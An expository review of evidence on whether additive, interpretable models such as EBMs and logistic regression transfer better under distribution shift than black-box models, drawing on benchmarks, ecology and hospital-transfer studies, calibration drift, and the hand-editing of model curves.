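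On unshifted regression data, the EBM ranked first on its own. Symbolic regression, IGANN and polynomial regression formed the next group, and the other five methods came last. Under shift, the EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest. Polynomial regression and decision trees dropped in the ranking, while LASSO held up comparatively well.

This result gives the additive form some support, since two of the three leading methods are additive and both methods that dropped can model interactions. But symbolic regression can also multiply features, and it did not drop. Polynomial regression has another weakness, because errors in its squared and cubic terms grow quickly outside the data, as they do in a cubic spline.

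In classification, Billa and colleagues found no consistent ranking of models, with or without a shift. The EBM had a slight advantage, naive Bayes did badly, and the other models' results overlapped so much that the differences were rarely significant. Naive Bayes is itself additive on the log-odds scale, so an additive form does not guarantee a good model. It estimates each feature's contribution separately, as if the features were independent within each class, whereas an EBM fits each feature's curve to what the other curves leave unexplained.

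The researchers also tried to predict, from properties such as a dataset's size and linearity, which of two methods would do better on it. For regression, this worked well on unshifted data but less well under shift, where the difference between linear and additive models became particularly hard to predict. For classification, it hardly worked.

The benchmark compares additive models with other interpretable models. It includes no random forest, boosted-tree model or ordinary neural network, so it can't settle whether additive models are more robust than black boxes. The main results under shift are also ranks, so a method can lose most of its accuracy and still rank first.

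### Why a held-out quarter is an unusual shift

For the regression datasets, Billa and colleagues created the shift by sorting the cases by outcome. They trained the models on three quarters of the range and tested them on the remaining quarter, and repeated this for each quarter. With house prices, for example, a model would learn from the cheapest three quarters of the houses and then predict the prices of the most expensive quarter.

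The test is an extreme label shift, since the training and test prices don't overlap. Real shifts rarely work like this. A lender may expand into a new city or face a recession, but it doesn't receive a batch of applicants selected for their outcomes.

Selecting by outcome also distorts the relation between features and outcome. Among houses of 100 square metres, for example, the ones that sold for surprisingly high prices are missing from the training data, so the model learns an average price that is too low. The test data contain only those sales, so the average there is too high, and no model could match both averages.

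Even perfect knowledge of the original relation would not help much. Suppose the features explain 80% of the variance in the outcome, and everything is normally distributed. A model that predicts the true average outcome for each set of feature values then has an R² of 0.80 on a random test set. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average outcome of the test cases.) Its R² is only 0.03 on the highest quarter of outcomes and about −3.5 on either of the two middle quarters, where outcomes vary so little that always predicting their average gives much smaller errors.

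The design of the test also affects the ranking. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in a leaf, so it can't predict a price above the highest one in its training data. When the most expensive quarter of houses is left out of training, all its predictions for that quarter are too low. Nearest neighbours has the same limit. An EBM adds up contributions from the features, so it can predict a higher price for a large house in a good area than for any house in the training data. This may be one reason why decision trees dropped in the ranking. Random forests share the limit but boosted trees don't, so if a black-box model were added to this test, the result could depend on which one was chosen.

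The shift for classification was milder. Billa and colleagues changed the share of positive cases in the test set by up to a factor of two. If 20% of all cases are positive, a test set with 40% positives leaves the rest of the data with 13%. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of positive cases the model flags with the share of flagged cases that are positive. F1 goes up when positives become more common, even if the model stays the same, so a higher score after this shift is not evidence of robustness. For example, a model that flags 70% of the positives and 10% of the negatives has an F1 of 0.67 when 20% of cases are positive and 0.76 when 40% are.

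### How much black-box models lose

TableShift, the benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, tests 19 methods, none of which is linear or additive. All are boosted trees, neural networks or special ways of training neural networks. But the benchmark uses real differences between groups, places and institutions, and it shows how large a loss in performance an additive model would have to improve on.

The table gives the accuracy lost by the better of two tuned boosted-tree models, XGBoost and LightGBM, on seven of the 15 tasks.

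| Prediction | What differs in the new data | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home-equity credit line | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance coverage | Disability status | 14.5 |
| High blood lead levels | Poverty level | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Receipt of food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
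| Income above $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

The median accuracy loss over all 15 tasks was 5.1 points. Gardner and colleagues accepted only tasks on which good models lost a significant amount of accuracy, so a shift picked at random would probably reduce accuracy less.

If an EBM started one point behind boosted trees on a task with the median loss, it would have to lose less than 4.1 points to end up ahead, or about a fifth less than the boosted trees. This is possible, but none of the 19 methods consistently beat boosted trees, even though many were designed for robustness.

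Accuracy before the shift, together with the change in how often the outcome occurred, explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after the shift. The type of model could still matter, because most of that variation is between tasks, some of which are much harder than others. Two models could differ by several points on the same task. The data and code are public, so anyone could add an EBM to the comparison.

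### Short formulas in the sciences

Materials scientists often want predictions for substances unlike any they have measured. *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022) compared interpretable and black-box models on nine such problems, including predicting the strength of concrete, the heat capacity of organic molecules and the weight of fish.

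The interpretable model was a linear function of a single constructed feature. To construct that feature, a program raised the original features to various powers or took their logarithms, then multiplied two to five of the results together. It did this 500,000 times and kept the product that correlated best with the outcome on a validation set. The black-box models were a random forest and a small neural network, both with default settings and all the original features.

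Muckley and colleagues simulated a shift by grouping similar cases into clusters and putting each whole cluster into the training, validation or test set. They compared this with ordinary random splits. Their error score is the typical error divided by the standard deviation of the test outcomes, so a model that always predicts the test average scores 1. The table shows the median scores and the share of variance they correspond to.

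| | Random split | New cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Error, single formula | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Error, black-box models | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Variance explained, single formula | 55% | 34% |
| Variance explained, black-box models | 89% | 41% |
| Comparisons won by black-box models | 87% | 60% |

The black-box models' error rose about three times as much as the formula's. They had been much more accurate than the formula on random splits, but now they were only slightly more accurate. Muckley and colleagues conclude that people often overstate the trade-off between interpretability and performance, especially for extrapolation. However, both kinds of model had become poor predictors, leaving well over half of the variance unexplained.

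The formulas are readable, but they are not additive in the original features. One of the best for the strength of concrete was

√cement · age^(1/4) / (√(fine aggregate) · water^(3/2))

where age is in days. The effect of more cement depends on the water, the aggregate and the age, so all four features interact. The logarithm of this product is a sum of one-feature terms, so if strength were exactly proportional to it, an additive model with a logarithmic link could express the same relation. The fitted line also has an intercept, which rules that out.

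The formula did best where a single product of features followed the outcome closely. For fish weight and heat capacity, it beat the black-box models on new clusters almost every time. The fish weight formula combined length, width and height, but it was not simply their product, which one might expect if weight were proportional to volume. Both formulas multiply several features, which suggests that a model extrapolates well when it has the right interactions, rather than when it has none. The results for airfoil noise, another of the nine problems, are consistent with this. The formula for it multiplied three features, and in the tests by Šola and colleagues, a NAM's error was more than three times that of an ordinary neural network.

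The comparison also favoured the formula. In the shifted tests, the validation set consisted of different clusters from the training set, so the program picked a formula that carried over to new clusters. The black-box models in the main comparison did not have this advantage. Black-box models can also get some of the benefit of a good formula. When the researchers gave them the constructed feature as an extra input, their extrapolation improved or stayed the same in most cases. Similarly, Shmuel, Glickman and Lazebnik (2024), in *Machine and deep learning performance in out-of-distribution regressions*, found on 15 datasets that features from symbolic regression improved results on shifted data by an average of 3.7% for conventional machine-learning models and 10.2% for deep learning.

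### Species in places without records

Ecologists use climate, terrain and soil to predict where a species lives. Their records often cover only some areas, so a model has to predict for places unlike those it learned from. Nearby sites also resemble each other, so a random split is too easy a test.

In *Flexible species distribution modelling methods perform well on spatially separated testing data*, Valavi, Elith and colleagues (2023) compared random splits of the data with splits into separate areas for 171 species in six regions. Several of their models were additive, including two regressions with only linear and squared terms and one model made of splines. The black-box models included boosted trees, random forests and a support vector machine. They also tested MaxEnt, a standard method in ecology that uses transformed features to estimate how suitable a site is for a species.

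Flexible methods did well in new areas, but a method can be flexible in this sense without including interactions. For the 43% of species with few records, Valavi and colleagues limited boosted trees to depth one, which makes the model additive. Each method was the best for at least a few species in both tests. In new areas, the method that most often had the highest AUC was an average of five models, including the additive spline model and a regression without interactions.

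The study also directly tests the additive restriction under a real change of location, which few studies do. For every species, the researchers reran boosted trees with depth one and let the software choose a new number of trees to compensate. They also ran two versions of MaxEnt, one with only linear and squared terms and one that added products of two features. The models in each pair differed mainly in whether they allowed interactions.

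Restricting the models to be additive made little difference on average, and the differences were not significant. Boosted trees did slightly better with interactions, while MaxEnt did slightly worse with them on both random and separate areas, perhaps because some species had too few records to support the extra terms. The test for boosted trees understates the effect of interactions, because the two versions had the same depth for 43% of the species. If all of the average difference came from the other 57%, it would be about 1.75 times as large among them.

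### Tabular foundation models

Pretrained networks have raised the standard that additive models have to meet. Erickson and colleagues found that the foundation model TabPFN v2 beat the other methods by a large margin on the TabArena datasets with at most 10,000 training rows and 500 features. In theory, additive models have their best chance on small datasets like these. But TabPFN has learned from millions of artificial tables which patterns are plausible, so it can be flexible without having to learn everything from a few hundred rows.

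*A Niche in the Machine* (Dinnage and Warren) tested a newer version, TabPFN-2.5, on 226 species from the same collection of ecological data. Their additive model used splines and had no interactions. They fine-tuned TabPFN on species data and gave it balanced samples of sites with and without records of the species. For the shifted test, they removed all training sites within 10 kilometres of any test site.

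| Model | Average AUC, all training sites |
|---|---|
| TabPFN, fine-tuned | 0.762 |
| MaxEnt (a newer implementation) | 0.732 |
| Random forest | 0.727 |
| Boosted trees | 0.724 |
| Additive model | 0.717 |

With the nearby sites removed, TabPFN scored 0.699 and the traditional methods, including the additive model, scored between 0.656 and 0.683. The additive model's score therefore fell by between 0.034 and 0.061, compared with 0.063 for TabPFN, but it was still at least 0.016 lower than TabPFN's. About 41 species dropped out of the shifted test because too little data remained, so part of each change may come from the different mix of species.

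TabPFN's lead is also partly due to fine-tuning, since the additive model learned each species from scratch. TabPFN scored 0.763 on species it had not seen during fine-tuning, so it did not simply memorise the test species. It probably learned how species tend to respond to climate and terrain. An additive model could in principle also borrow information across species, for instance by starting from curves shared by similar species, but Dinnage and Warren did not test such a model.

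## Do additive models transfer better between hospitals?

Each hospital produces its own data, whereas ecologists can use the same climate maps in every region. When researchers apply a model at a new hospital, the patients, measurements and treatments therefore all change at once. They study how the model performs there through external validation, which means testing a fitted model on data from another place, institution or period.

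*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses intensive-care records from Dresden and Boston, which show how much hospital data can differ. The Dresden patients came from surgical and anaesthetic units, while the Boston patients came from five kinds of intensive-care unit. Lactate measurements are missing for 40% of patients in Boston and 0.3% in Dresden, and breathing rates are missing for 0.2% in Boston and 42% in Dresden. The average recorded share of oxygen in the air patients breathe is 55% in Boston and 31% in Dresden, probably because Dresden's staff enter 21%, the share in ordinary air, for patients who are not on a ventilator.

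If one hospital responds to a warning sign faster than another, fewer of its patients with that sign will die. The same measurement then indicates a different risk at each hospital, which is called concept shift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that validation is never finished, because such differences exist between hospitals and arise over time.

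### Between Dresden and Boston

Bohlen and colleagues had records of 25,062 patients from Dresden and 94,458 from Boston, the latter from the public database MIMIC-IV. They used 28 routine features, such as heart rate and blood values, and left out medications and reasons for admission because these vary more between hospitals. The models predicted whether a patient would die in intensive care, stay there for at least seven days, or return within 72 hours of leaving.

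The researchers sorted six models by complexity: low (logistic regression and a decision tree), medium (the EBM and IGANN) and high (XGBoost and a neural network). All the low- and medium-complexity models except the decision tree are additive. The researchers trained each model at one hospital and then used it to make predictions at both. The table shows the smallest and largest losses in AUC, in points of 0.01.

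| Task and direction | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Best model at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Dresden to Boston | 6.5 (logistic regression) | 11.5 (neural network) | EBM |
| Death, Boston to Dresden | 6.1 (logistic regression) | 10.2 (neural network) | EBM |
| Long stay, Dresden to Boston | 0.8 (logistic regression) | 8.9 (neural network) | Logistic regression |
| Long stay, Boston to Dresden | 15.0 (logistic regression) | 20.1 (XGBoost) | Logistic regression |
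| Readmission, Dresden to Boston | 1.2 (decision tree) | 9.6 (neural network) | EBM or logistic regression |
| Readmission, Boston to Dresden | 4.3 (logistic regression) | 9.2 (XGBoost) | EBM or logistic regression |

On readmissions, the EBM was best in one direction and logistic regression in the other, so an additive model came first in all six transfers. This is stronger evidence than a smaller drop in performance alone. XGBoost predicted deaths slightly better than the EBM at the hospital where they were trained, with an AUC of 0.897 against 0.893 in Dresden and 0.885 against 0.876 in Boston, but the EBM did better at the new hospital.

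The EBM tended to lose less performance than most of the other models when predicting deaths, but not when predicting readmissions. Bohlen and colleagues ranked the six models by how much performance they lost, with 1 for the smallest loss. The EBM's average rank was 2.1 for deaths but 4.0 for readmissions, slightly worse than the middle rank of 3.5. Its readmission predictions at the new hospital were still among the best because it had started from a high level.

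The large losses on long stays are partly due to long stays being harder to predict in Dresden. XGBoost's score fell from 0.784 in Boston to about 0.58 in Dresden (0.5 is no better than guessing). But even the best model trained in Dresden scored only 0.737 there, so the harder task accounts for almost five of the 20 points lost. The researchers suspect that the rest is related to how each hospital decides when a patient can leave.

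Plots of the fitted models showed that the effects of some features reversed between hospitals. Higher levels of the blood protein albumin were associated with a lower risk of death in the Boston data, as doctors would expect, but with a higher risk in the Dresden data. The effect of the oxygen share also reversed. Other effects were stable. For example, the EBM found the lowest risk at a heart rate of 70 to 80 beats per minute at both hospitals. Checking the inputs alone would not have revealed the albumin problem, since albumin levels were similar at the two hospitals.

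Additivity doesn't prevent a model from learning a reversed effect. Logistic regression, the EBM and XGBoost all learned the same reversed effects, so these can't explain why XGBoost lost more performance. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that the complex models also learned subtle patterns specific to one hospital. That fits the overfitting argument, but the experiment didn't test the effect of interactions separately. Including a version of XGBoost with trees of depth one, which can't model interactions, would have shown whether interactions caused the larger loss.

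The researchers also asked how much local data a hospital needs before outside data stop helping. They trained models to predict deaths using data from 250 to 16,000 Dresden patients, with and without data from 55,832 Boston patients. The Boston data stopped helping logistic regression at about 500 local patients, the EBM at 1,250 and XGBoost at 4,250. This would make sense if models with fewer values to estimate need fewer cases. But a model that can't learn much from extra data will also reach this point early, so a low threshold doesn't mean the model is accurate. The researchers recommend logistic regression for roughly 250 to 2,000 local patients and the EBM for 500 to 3,000, and consider XGBoost competitive only above about 4,500.

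### Additivity or the size of the model?

A larger study found that XGBoost transferred as well as logistic regression, an additive model. In *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, John, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained models on six health databases and tested them on eleven, from North America, Europe and Asia. They compared logistic regression and XGBoost with two deep neural networks, ResNet and Transformer. The models predicted dementia within five years, lung cancer within three, and bipolar disorder within one year of a diagnosis of depression.

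The four methods did not differ significantly on the databases used for training. On other databases, logistic regression and XGBoost both ranked significantly higher than the deep networks and did not differ significantly from each other.

This comparison separates the effect of additivity from that of model size unusually well. Nearly all the features were yes-or-no facts, such as whether a doctor had prescribed a certain drug in the past year. A straight line fits a feature with only two values as well as any curve, because it can pass through any two points. So except for age and an index of other illnesses, logistic regression was as flexible as any additive model, and XGBoost differed mainly in being able to model interactions. Those interactions seem to have made little difference to how well it transferred.

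The amount of training data mattered more. The deep networks did worse when trained on the four smaller databases, but no methods differed significantly when trained on the two largest. The number of dementia cases ranged from 587 in a South Korean hospital's records to 306,923 in an American database. Lung cancer was much rarer, and one Transformer trained on only 41 cases had an AUC of 0.85 at its own hospital but did poorly elsewhere.

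XGBoost may have transferred worse between Dresden and Boston because most features in that comparison were continuous measurements. Trees can learn fine thresholds from continuous measurements, but not from yes-or-no diagnoses, and those thresholds may depend on one hospital's equipment or recording habits. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Training on several hospitals can also help black-box models. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) reports on deep networks that predicted death, kidney injury and sepsis in four intensive-care databases. Networks trained on several databases lost less performance when tested on a new one, and often did as well there as the best network trained on a single database. But they frequently overestimated patients' risks.

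### Pregnancy complications at new hospitals

In *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023), Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues tested EBMs on records of 158,629 births at 20 hospitals in the north-western United States. They trained models on data from some of the hospitals, which had about 75% of the patients, and tested them on data from the others. The table shows the AUC at the new hospitals. The margins of error are between 0.010 and 0.019.

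| Complication | EBM | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness of the mother | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.679 | 0.683 | 0.677 |
| Baby's shoulder stuck during birth | 0.744 | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.713 | 0.752 |
| Pre-eclampsia before 37 weeks | 0.767 | 0.735 | 0.767 | 0.749 | 0.754 |
| Stillbirth before labour | 0.710 | 0.691 | 0.714 | 0.713 | 0.706 |
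| Average | 0.730 | 0.713 | 0.728 | 0.715 | 0.722 |

The EBM's average lead over XGBoost is 0.002, far smaller than the margins of error. Its lead over logistic regression is larger, especially for pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). Limiting each feature to a straight-line effect therefore seems to have reduced accuracy more than leaving out complex interactions did. However, the EBM could also use ten pairs of features, which may explain part of its lead over logistic regression.

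All of these scores come from the new hospitals, so they don't show which model's performance dropped the most. The change of hospital was also fairly mild, since all 20 hospitals belonged to the same regional quality programme and the researchers made sure that both groups included hospitals at each level of care. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the models for stuck shoulders relied heavily on the baby's actual weight, which doctors can only estimate before the birth.

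Bosschieter and colleagues, including Caruana, also checked whether the EBM's curves settled down as the training data grew. For one important feature per complication, they compared the curves learned from part of the data with the curve learned from all of it, and the difference shrank quickly as they added data. They measured the difference with the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that lets a person walk along one curve and a dog along the other without either turning back. For features with only a few categories, they used an ordinary average error instead. This stability is evidence that the EBM isn't fitting chance patterns in its sample, but, as the albumin example shows, data from another hospital could still produce different curves.

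### When the ranking is right but the risks are wrong

AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. If a model doubles every patient's predicted odds of death, its AUC stays the same, but the predictions will mislead a doctor who reads them. A model can therefore rank patients well but be poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks don't match how often the outcome occurs.

Lynam, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms*, measured both. Their models classified adults' diabetes as type 1 or type 2 using seven features, including age, body-mass index and a blood test for certain antibodies. They trained the models on 960 people from Exeter and tested them on 504 from the Oxford area, who were younger on average and more often had type 1 diabetes (21% against 14%).

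The calibration slope in the table shows how far the log-odds of the predictions are from the best fit to the new patients. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

| Model | AUC, Exeter | AUC, Oxford | Calibration slope, Oxford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Neural network | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
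| Support vector machine | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| MARS (regression with bent lines) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| Boosted trees | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.50 |

Logistic regression had the highest AUC at the new site, but the neural network and boosted trees had the best calibration. If the overall level of risk is right, a prediction of 10% corresponds to a true risk of about 12% for logistic regression and about 4% for the random forest.

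These differences matter most near the predicted risk at which a doctor would change the treatment. Logistic regression was at least as useful as the other models over a wide range of these cut-offs, but it overestimated risks above 85% and did worse at high cut-offs. Lynam and colleagues consider low cut-offs more realistic, because failing to give insulin to someone with type 1 diabetes can be fatal.

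The models may have performed so similarly because interactions between features could add little to the predictions in this task. Three of the seven features were strong predictors, and the predictions of logistic regression and the neural network had a correlation of 0.992. Such a result shows that a simple model can be good enough, but not how well a black-box model transfers when it has learned something quite different from an additive one.

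John and colleagues also found that ResNet was the worst calibrated model on new databases. Among models that ranked patients reasonably well, with an AUC of at least 0.70, they found no significant difference in calibration.

### Calibration drift

A model's calibration can also worsen over time at a single hospital. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compares seven regression and machine-learning models that predicted kidney injury and death within 30 days for patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals. All seven continued to rank patients well, but their calibration deteriorated. The random forest and neural network models drifted less than the regressions, contrary to the claim that additive models are more robust. One reason could be that the regressions lacked interactions. If an additive model omits an interaction, a change in the mix of patients can make its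 predicted risks wrong, as in the earlier example where the outcome was a product of two features.

However, the review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* reports that in a study of hospital readmissions, logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 over time, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93. The review warrants some caution because it attributes the random forest's slope of 1.41 in the diabetes study to overfitting, which makes predictions too extreme and so pushes the slope below 1.

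The records a hospital keeps may matter more than the type of model. *Validation is not enough* followed several clinical systems after hospitals started using them. Calibration worsened earlier and more than AUC did. The decline was more closely associated with missing inputs, delayed data and changes in the available features than with changes in the patients. A hospital that monitors only AUC could miss the problem for a long time.

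Recalibration can correct much of this drift. In the simplest version, an analyst uses recent outcomes to re-estimate the overall level of risk and the slope. This works for both additive and black-box models, so if the hospital has recent outcomes, poor calibration is a weaker reason to reject a model than poor ranking.

### Which process generated the data

Real datasets don't show why one method outperforms another. In a simulation, researchers know the true function, but their choice of function can decide the result. *A scoping methodological review of simulation studies* notes that a simulation with few features and no interactions may favour simple models, while one with more features than cases can make a standard regression fail. The review recommends a design by Austin, Harrell and Steyerberg (2021), who used each method in turn to generate the data in *Predictive performance of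 machine and statistical learning methods*.

They used the records of heart-attack and heart-failure patients in Ontario, with 33 and 28 features respectively. For each disease, over 8,000 patients from 1999–2001 served for training and at least 7,000 from 2004–05 for testing. The simulation with a random forest, for example, went as follows:

- Fit a random forest to the earlier patients' real outcomes.
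- Use it to assign every patient in both periods a risk of death within 30 days.
- Draw a new outcome for each patient at random, according to that risk.
- Train all six methods on the earlier patients' new outcomes and test them on the later patients.

Austin and colleagues drew new outcomes 1,000 times. They then repeated the whole procedure, using each of the other five methods to generate the risks: boosted trees, bagged trees (a random forest that considers every feature at every split), two penalised regressions with straight lines, and a logistic regression with splines, which is an additive model with smooth curves.

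The additive spline model and boosted trees had high AUCs almost regardless of which method had generated the outcomes. On the heart-attack data, the spline model was among the best even when trees had generated the outcomes, and bagged trees always had the lowest AUC, even on outcomes they had generated. Knowing the form of the true function is therefore not enough to pick the best method, because a method of the right form can still learn badly from limited data.

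The random forest's predicted risks had the lowest average squared error when bagged trees or a random forest had generated the outcomes. The lasso, a penalised regression, was often the best calibrated when a regression had generated the outcomes.

The design has two features that may help the additive model. Each simulated outcome follows the same function in both periods, so the test includes a small covariate shift but no concept shift. The functions also come from models fitted to data from real heart patients. If the real risks are nearly additive on the log-odds scale, even a random forest will learn a nearly additive function, and the test will contain few strong interactions.

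### Few hospitals and small differences

Most of these studies have thousands of patients but few hospitals. Bohlen and colleagues trained five versions of each model and tested each on five slightly different sets of patients. Their significance tests rely on the resulting 25 scores per transfer, all from the same two hospitals. The tests therefore show that other patients from Dresden and Boston would probably produce a similar ranking, but not that patients from a third hospital would. If additive and black-box models were equally likely to do better in each transfer, additive models would still do better in both directions a quarter of the time. The three tasks add some evidence, but less than three separate pairs of hospitals would, because the tasks share patients and features.

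Overlapping confidence intervals also don't prove that two models are equally good. In the diabetes study, the interval for logistic regression at the new site ran from 0.92 to 0.97, which implies a standard error of about 0.013. All the models were tested on the same patients, so chance affects their scores in similar ways. If another model had the same standard error and the two scores had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be only 0.006, compared with 0.018 if the models had been tested on different patients. Even with the smaller standard error, a lead of 0.01 would be uncertain.

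Unequal tuning can favour either type of model. Austin and colleagues cite a review of 71 clinical studies in which machine learning had no advantage over logistic regression in the comparisons with a low risk of bias. In the other comparisons, its advantage was large enough to raise an AUC from 0.75 to 0.81. John and colleagues had limited computing time for their deep networks, which may have made the networks look worse than they are.

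Bohlen and colleagues tuned every model, but they chose the settings that worked best at the hospital where the model was trained, which may not be the best settings for use at another hospital. Rubachev and colleagues found that, in the large tabular datasets they studied, tuning on data that resembled the new conditions removed much of the harm to neural networks' performance. A developer with records from three hospitals could train on one, tune on the second and test on the third. XGBoost might then use shallower trees and lose less accuracy at a new hospital.

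## Does being able to read the model make it more robust?

Inspecting a model's curves requires no new data, whereas a developer can tune the model on a second hospital's records only if that hospital shares them. A doctor who sees a curve that makes no medical sense, such as the one for albumin in Dresden, can correct it before anyone uses the model elsewhere. Robustness gained this way depends on people finding the right faults and fixing them well, while an EBM would have any robustness that comes from its additive form even if nobody looked at its curves.

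### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others.

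The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Suppose 6% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a risk of 6%. If doctors then treat these patients at home because their predicted risk is low, 20% of them die. Using the model has caused a concept shift. Testing the model on other patients from the same records can't reveal the problem, because those patients received intensive care too.

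The researchers knew how to correct the neural networks for asthma, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive care. The researchers instead used logistic regression, whose weight for asthma was easy to change by hand.

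Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to data on 14,199 patients from the project. It had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. An analyst can set asthma's contribution to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other curves.

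Editing the model's asthma term would be more reliable than deleting the asthma column and retraining, because retraining could shift part of the effect to related features such as wheezing. But if the curve for chronic lung disease already contains part of the effect, editing the asthma term doesn't remove that part.

Removing a real pattern usually makes a model less accurate on past patients, so whether to remove it depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) considers the unedited model suitable for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before it guides treatment. Caruana and colleagues did not measure how much the edit would help if care changed. A direct test would mean giving some asthmatic patients less care, which would be unethical.

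### Doctors inspect a readmission model

Doctors at University Hospital Münster inspected every part of an EBM before it was finished. The model predicted whether a patient leaving intensive care would return or die within three days, which happened after 5.7% of 15,589 stays between 2006 and 2019. The researchers set aside the two most recent years for validation and testing. They selected 80 single-feature curves from 1,423 candidate features, then added five feature pairs.

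Two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed all 85 functions in four hours, about three minutes per function. They had agreed beforehand on four kinds of fault to look for.

| Fault | Functions affected |
|---|---|
| Reproduces an unfair difference in health care | 0 |
| Reflects how the data were produced | 8 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 |
| Can't be interpreted | 17 |

The team removed 18 functions and kept another 15 despite their faults, generally because the fault was unclear or affected few patients. The reasons for removal were lack of interpretability (ten functions), data artefacts (six) and conflicts with medical knowledge (six), and some functions had more than one fault. The removed functions included all five pairs and five curves for a blood-clotting test that the hospital had measured differently since 2019. Those five curves could easily have caused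 wrong predictions for new patients.

The table shows the AUC at each stage and the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out a rare outcome.

| Model | AUC | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| EBM, all 1,423 curves | 0.652 | 0.151 |
| EBM, 80 curves | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| EBM, 80 curves and five pairs | 0.646 | 0.113 |
| EBM after inspection, 67 curves | 0.680 | 0.119 |
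| Gradient boosting, all features | 0.665 | 0.123 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.594 | 0.095 |
| Logistic regression, 130 features | 0.587 | 0.092 |

The final EBM had a higher AUC than gradient boosting (0.680 against 0.665), but the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 0.025 and 0.036). The EBM's AUC was 0.681 before the researchers added the pairs, 0.646 with them, and 0.680 after inspection. Dropping the pairs could therefore account for the whole improvement after inspection, and a routine check of their effect on accuracy could have led to the same decision without doctors inspecting the model. Removing the other 13 curves apparently made little difference to the AUC.

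The researchers then retrained both models on the MIMIC-IV database from Boston, where the EBM had an AUC of 0.760 and gradient boosting 0.772. The selected features were useful in Boston, and the EBM was again about as accurate as gradient boosting. The researchers call this external validation, but because they retrained the models, it doesn't show whether the curves that the doctors had approved in Münster would work in Boston. Neither test isolates the effect of editing, because there was no unedited EBM for comparison.

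The team found it hard to decide which curves to remove. They tended to make up explanations without clear evidence, and they relied more on the model when a curve was hard to interpret. The researchers expect that doctors would often disagree about what to remove.

### Monotonicity and editing tools

Deleting a curve is drastic when only part of it looks wrong. A monotonicity constraint is a milder change that requires the curve, or a section of it, to go only up or only down.

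*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets people edit the curves of an additive model on screen. To make a section of a curve monotonic, it uses isotonic regression, which finds the smallest changes that remove every step in the wrong direction, giving more weight to values with many cases. Suppose a risk curve should rise, but its scores in four neighbouring age bands are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. If the second band has 50 patients and the third has 150, both get the weighted average, (50 × 0.5 + 150 × 0.3)/200 = 0.35, so the score based on fewer patients changes more.

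The program can also smooth, flatten or delete part of a curve. It shows how each edit changes accuracy and which groups are affected, and users can undo any edit. Wang and colleagues used it with a physician on the pneumonia model, which predicted a sudden fall in risk above the age of 100. They raised the predicted risk for these patients to that of slightly younger ones. In a sample of 5,000 training cases, the edit affected 28 patients and caused two more of them to be misclassified, so accuracy fell by 0.0004.

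A physician editing a model that predicts sepsis in children raised the risk scores for very low blood pressure. Many of those readings were probably errors, but the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. An edit can therefore reflect a judgement about which mistakes are worse, as well as medical knowledge.

Wang and colleagues report no test of these edits on shifted data. One of the seven data scientists they interviewed said that monotonic curves without small bumps had been more accurate in deployment, but the paper gives no figures for this.

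### Costs on old data and gains on new data

Editing can reduce performance by much more than 0.0004. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) used an EBM to predict at which of 7,291 sites the ground slid sideways in the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. In the EBM, very shallow groundwater lowered the predicted chance of sliding, but engineers expect it to raise the chance. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground slid at two of them.

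The researchers replaced two curves with smooth monotonic ones and a third with a single step, and corrected parts of three pairwise functions. Accuracy on other sites from the same earthquake fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits fixed 56 wrong predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong.

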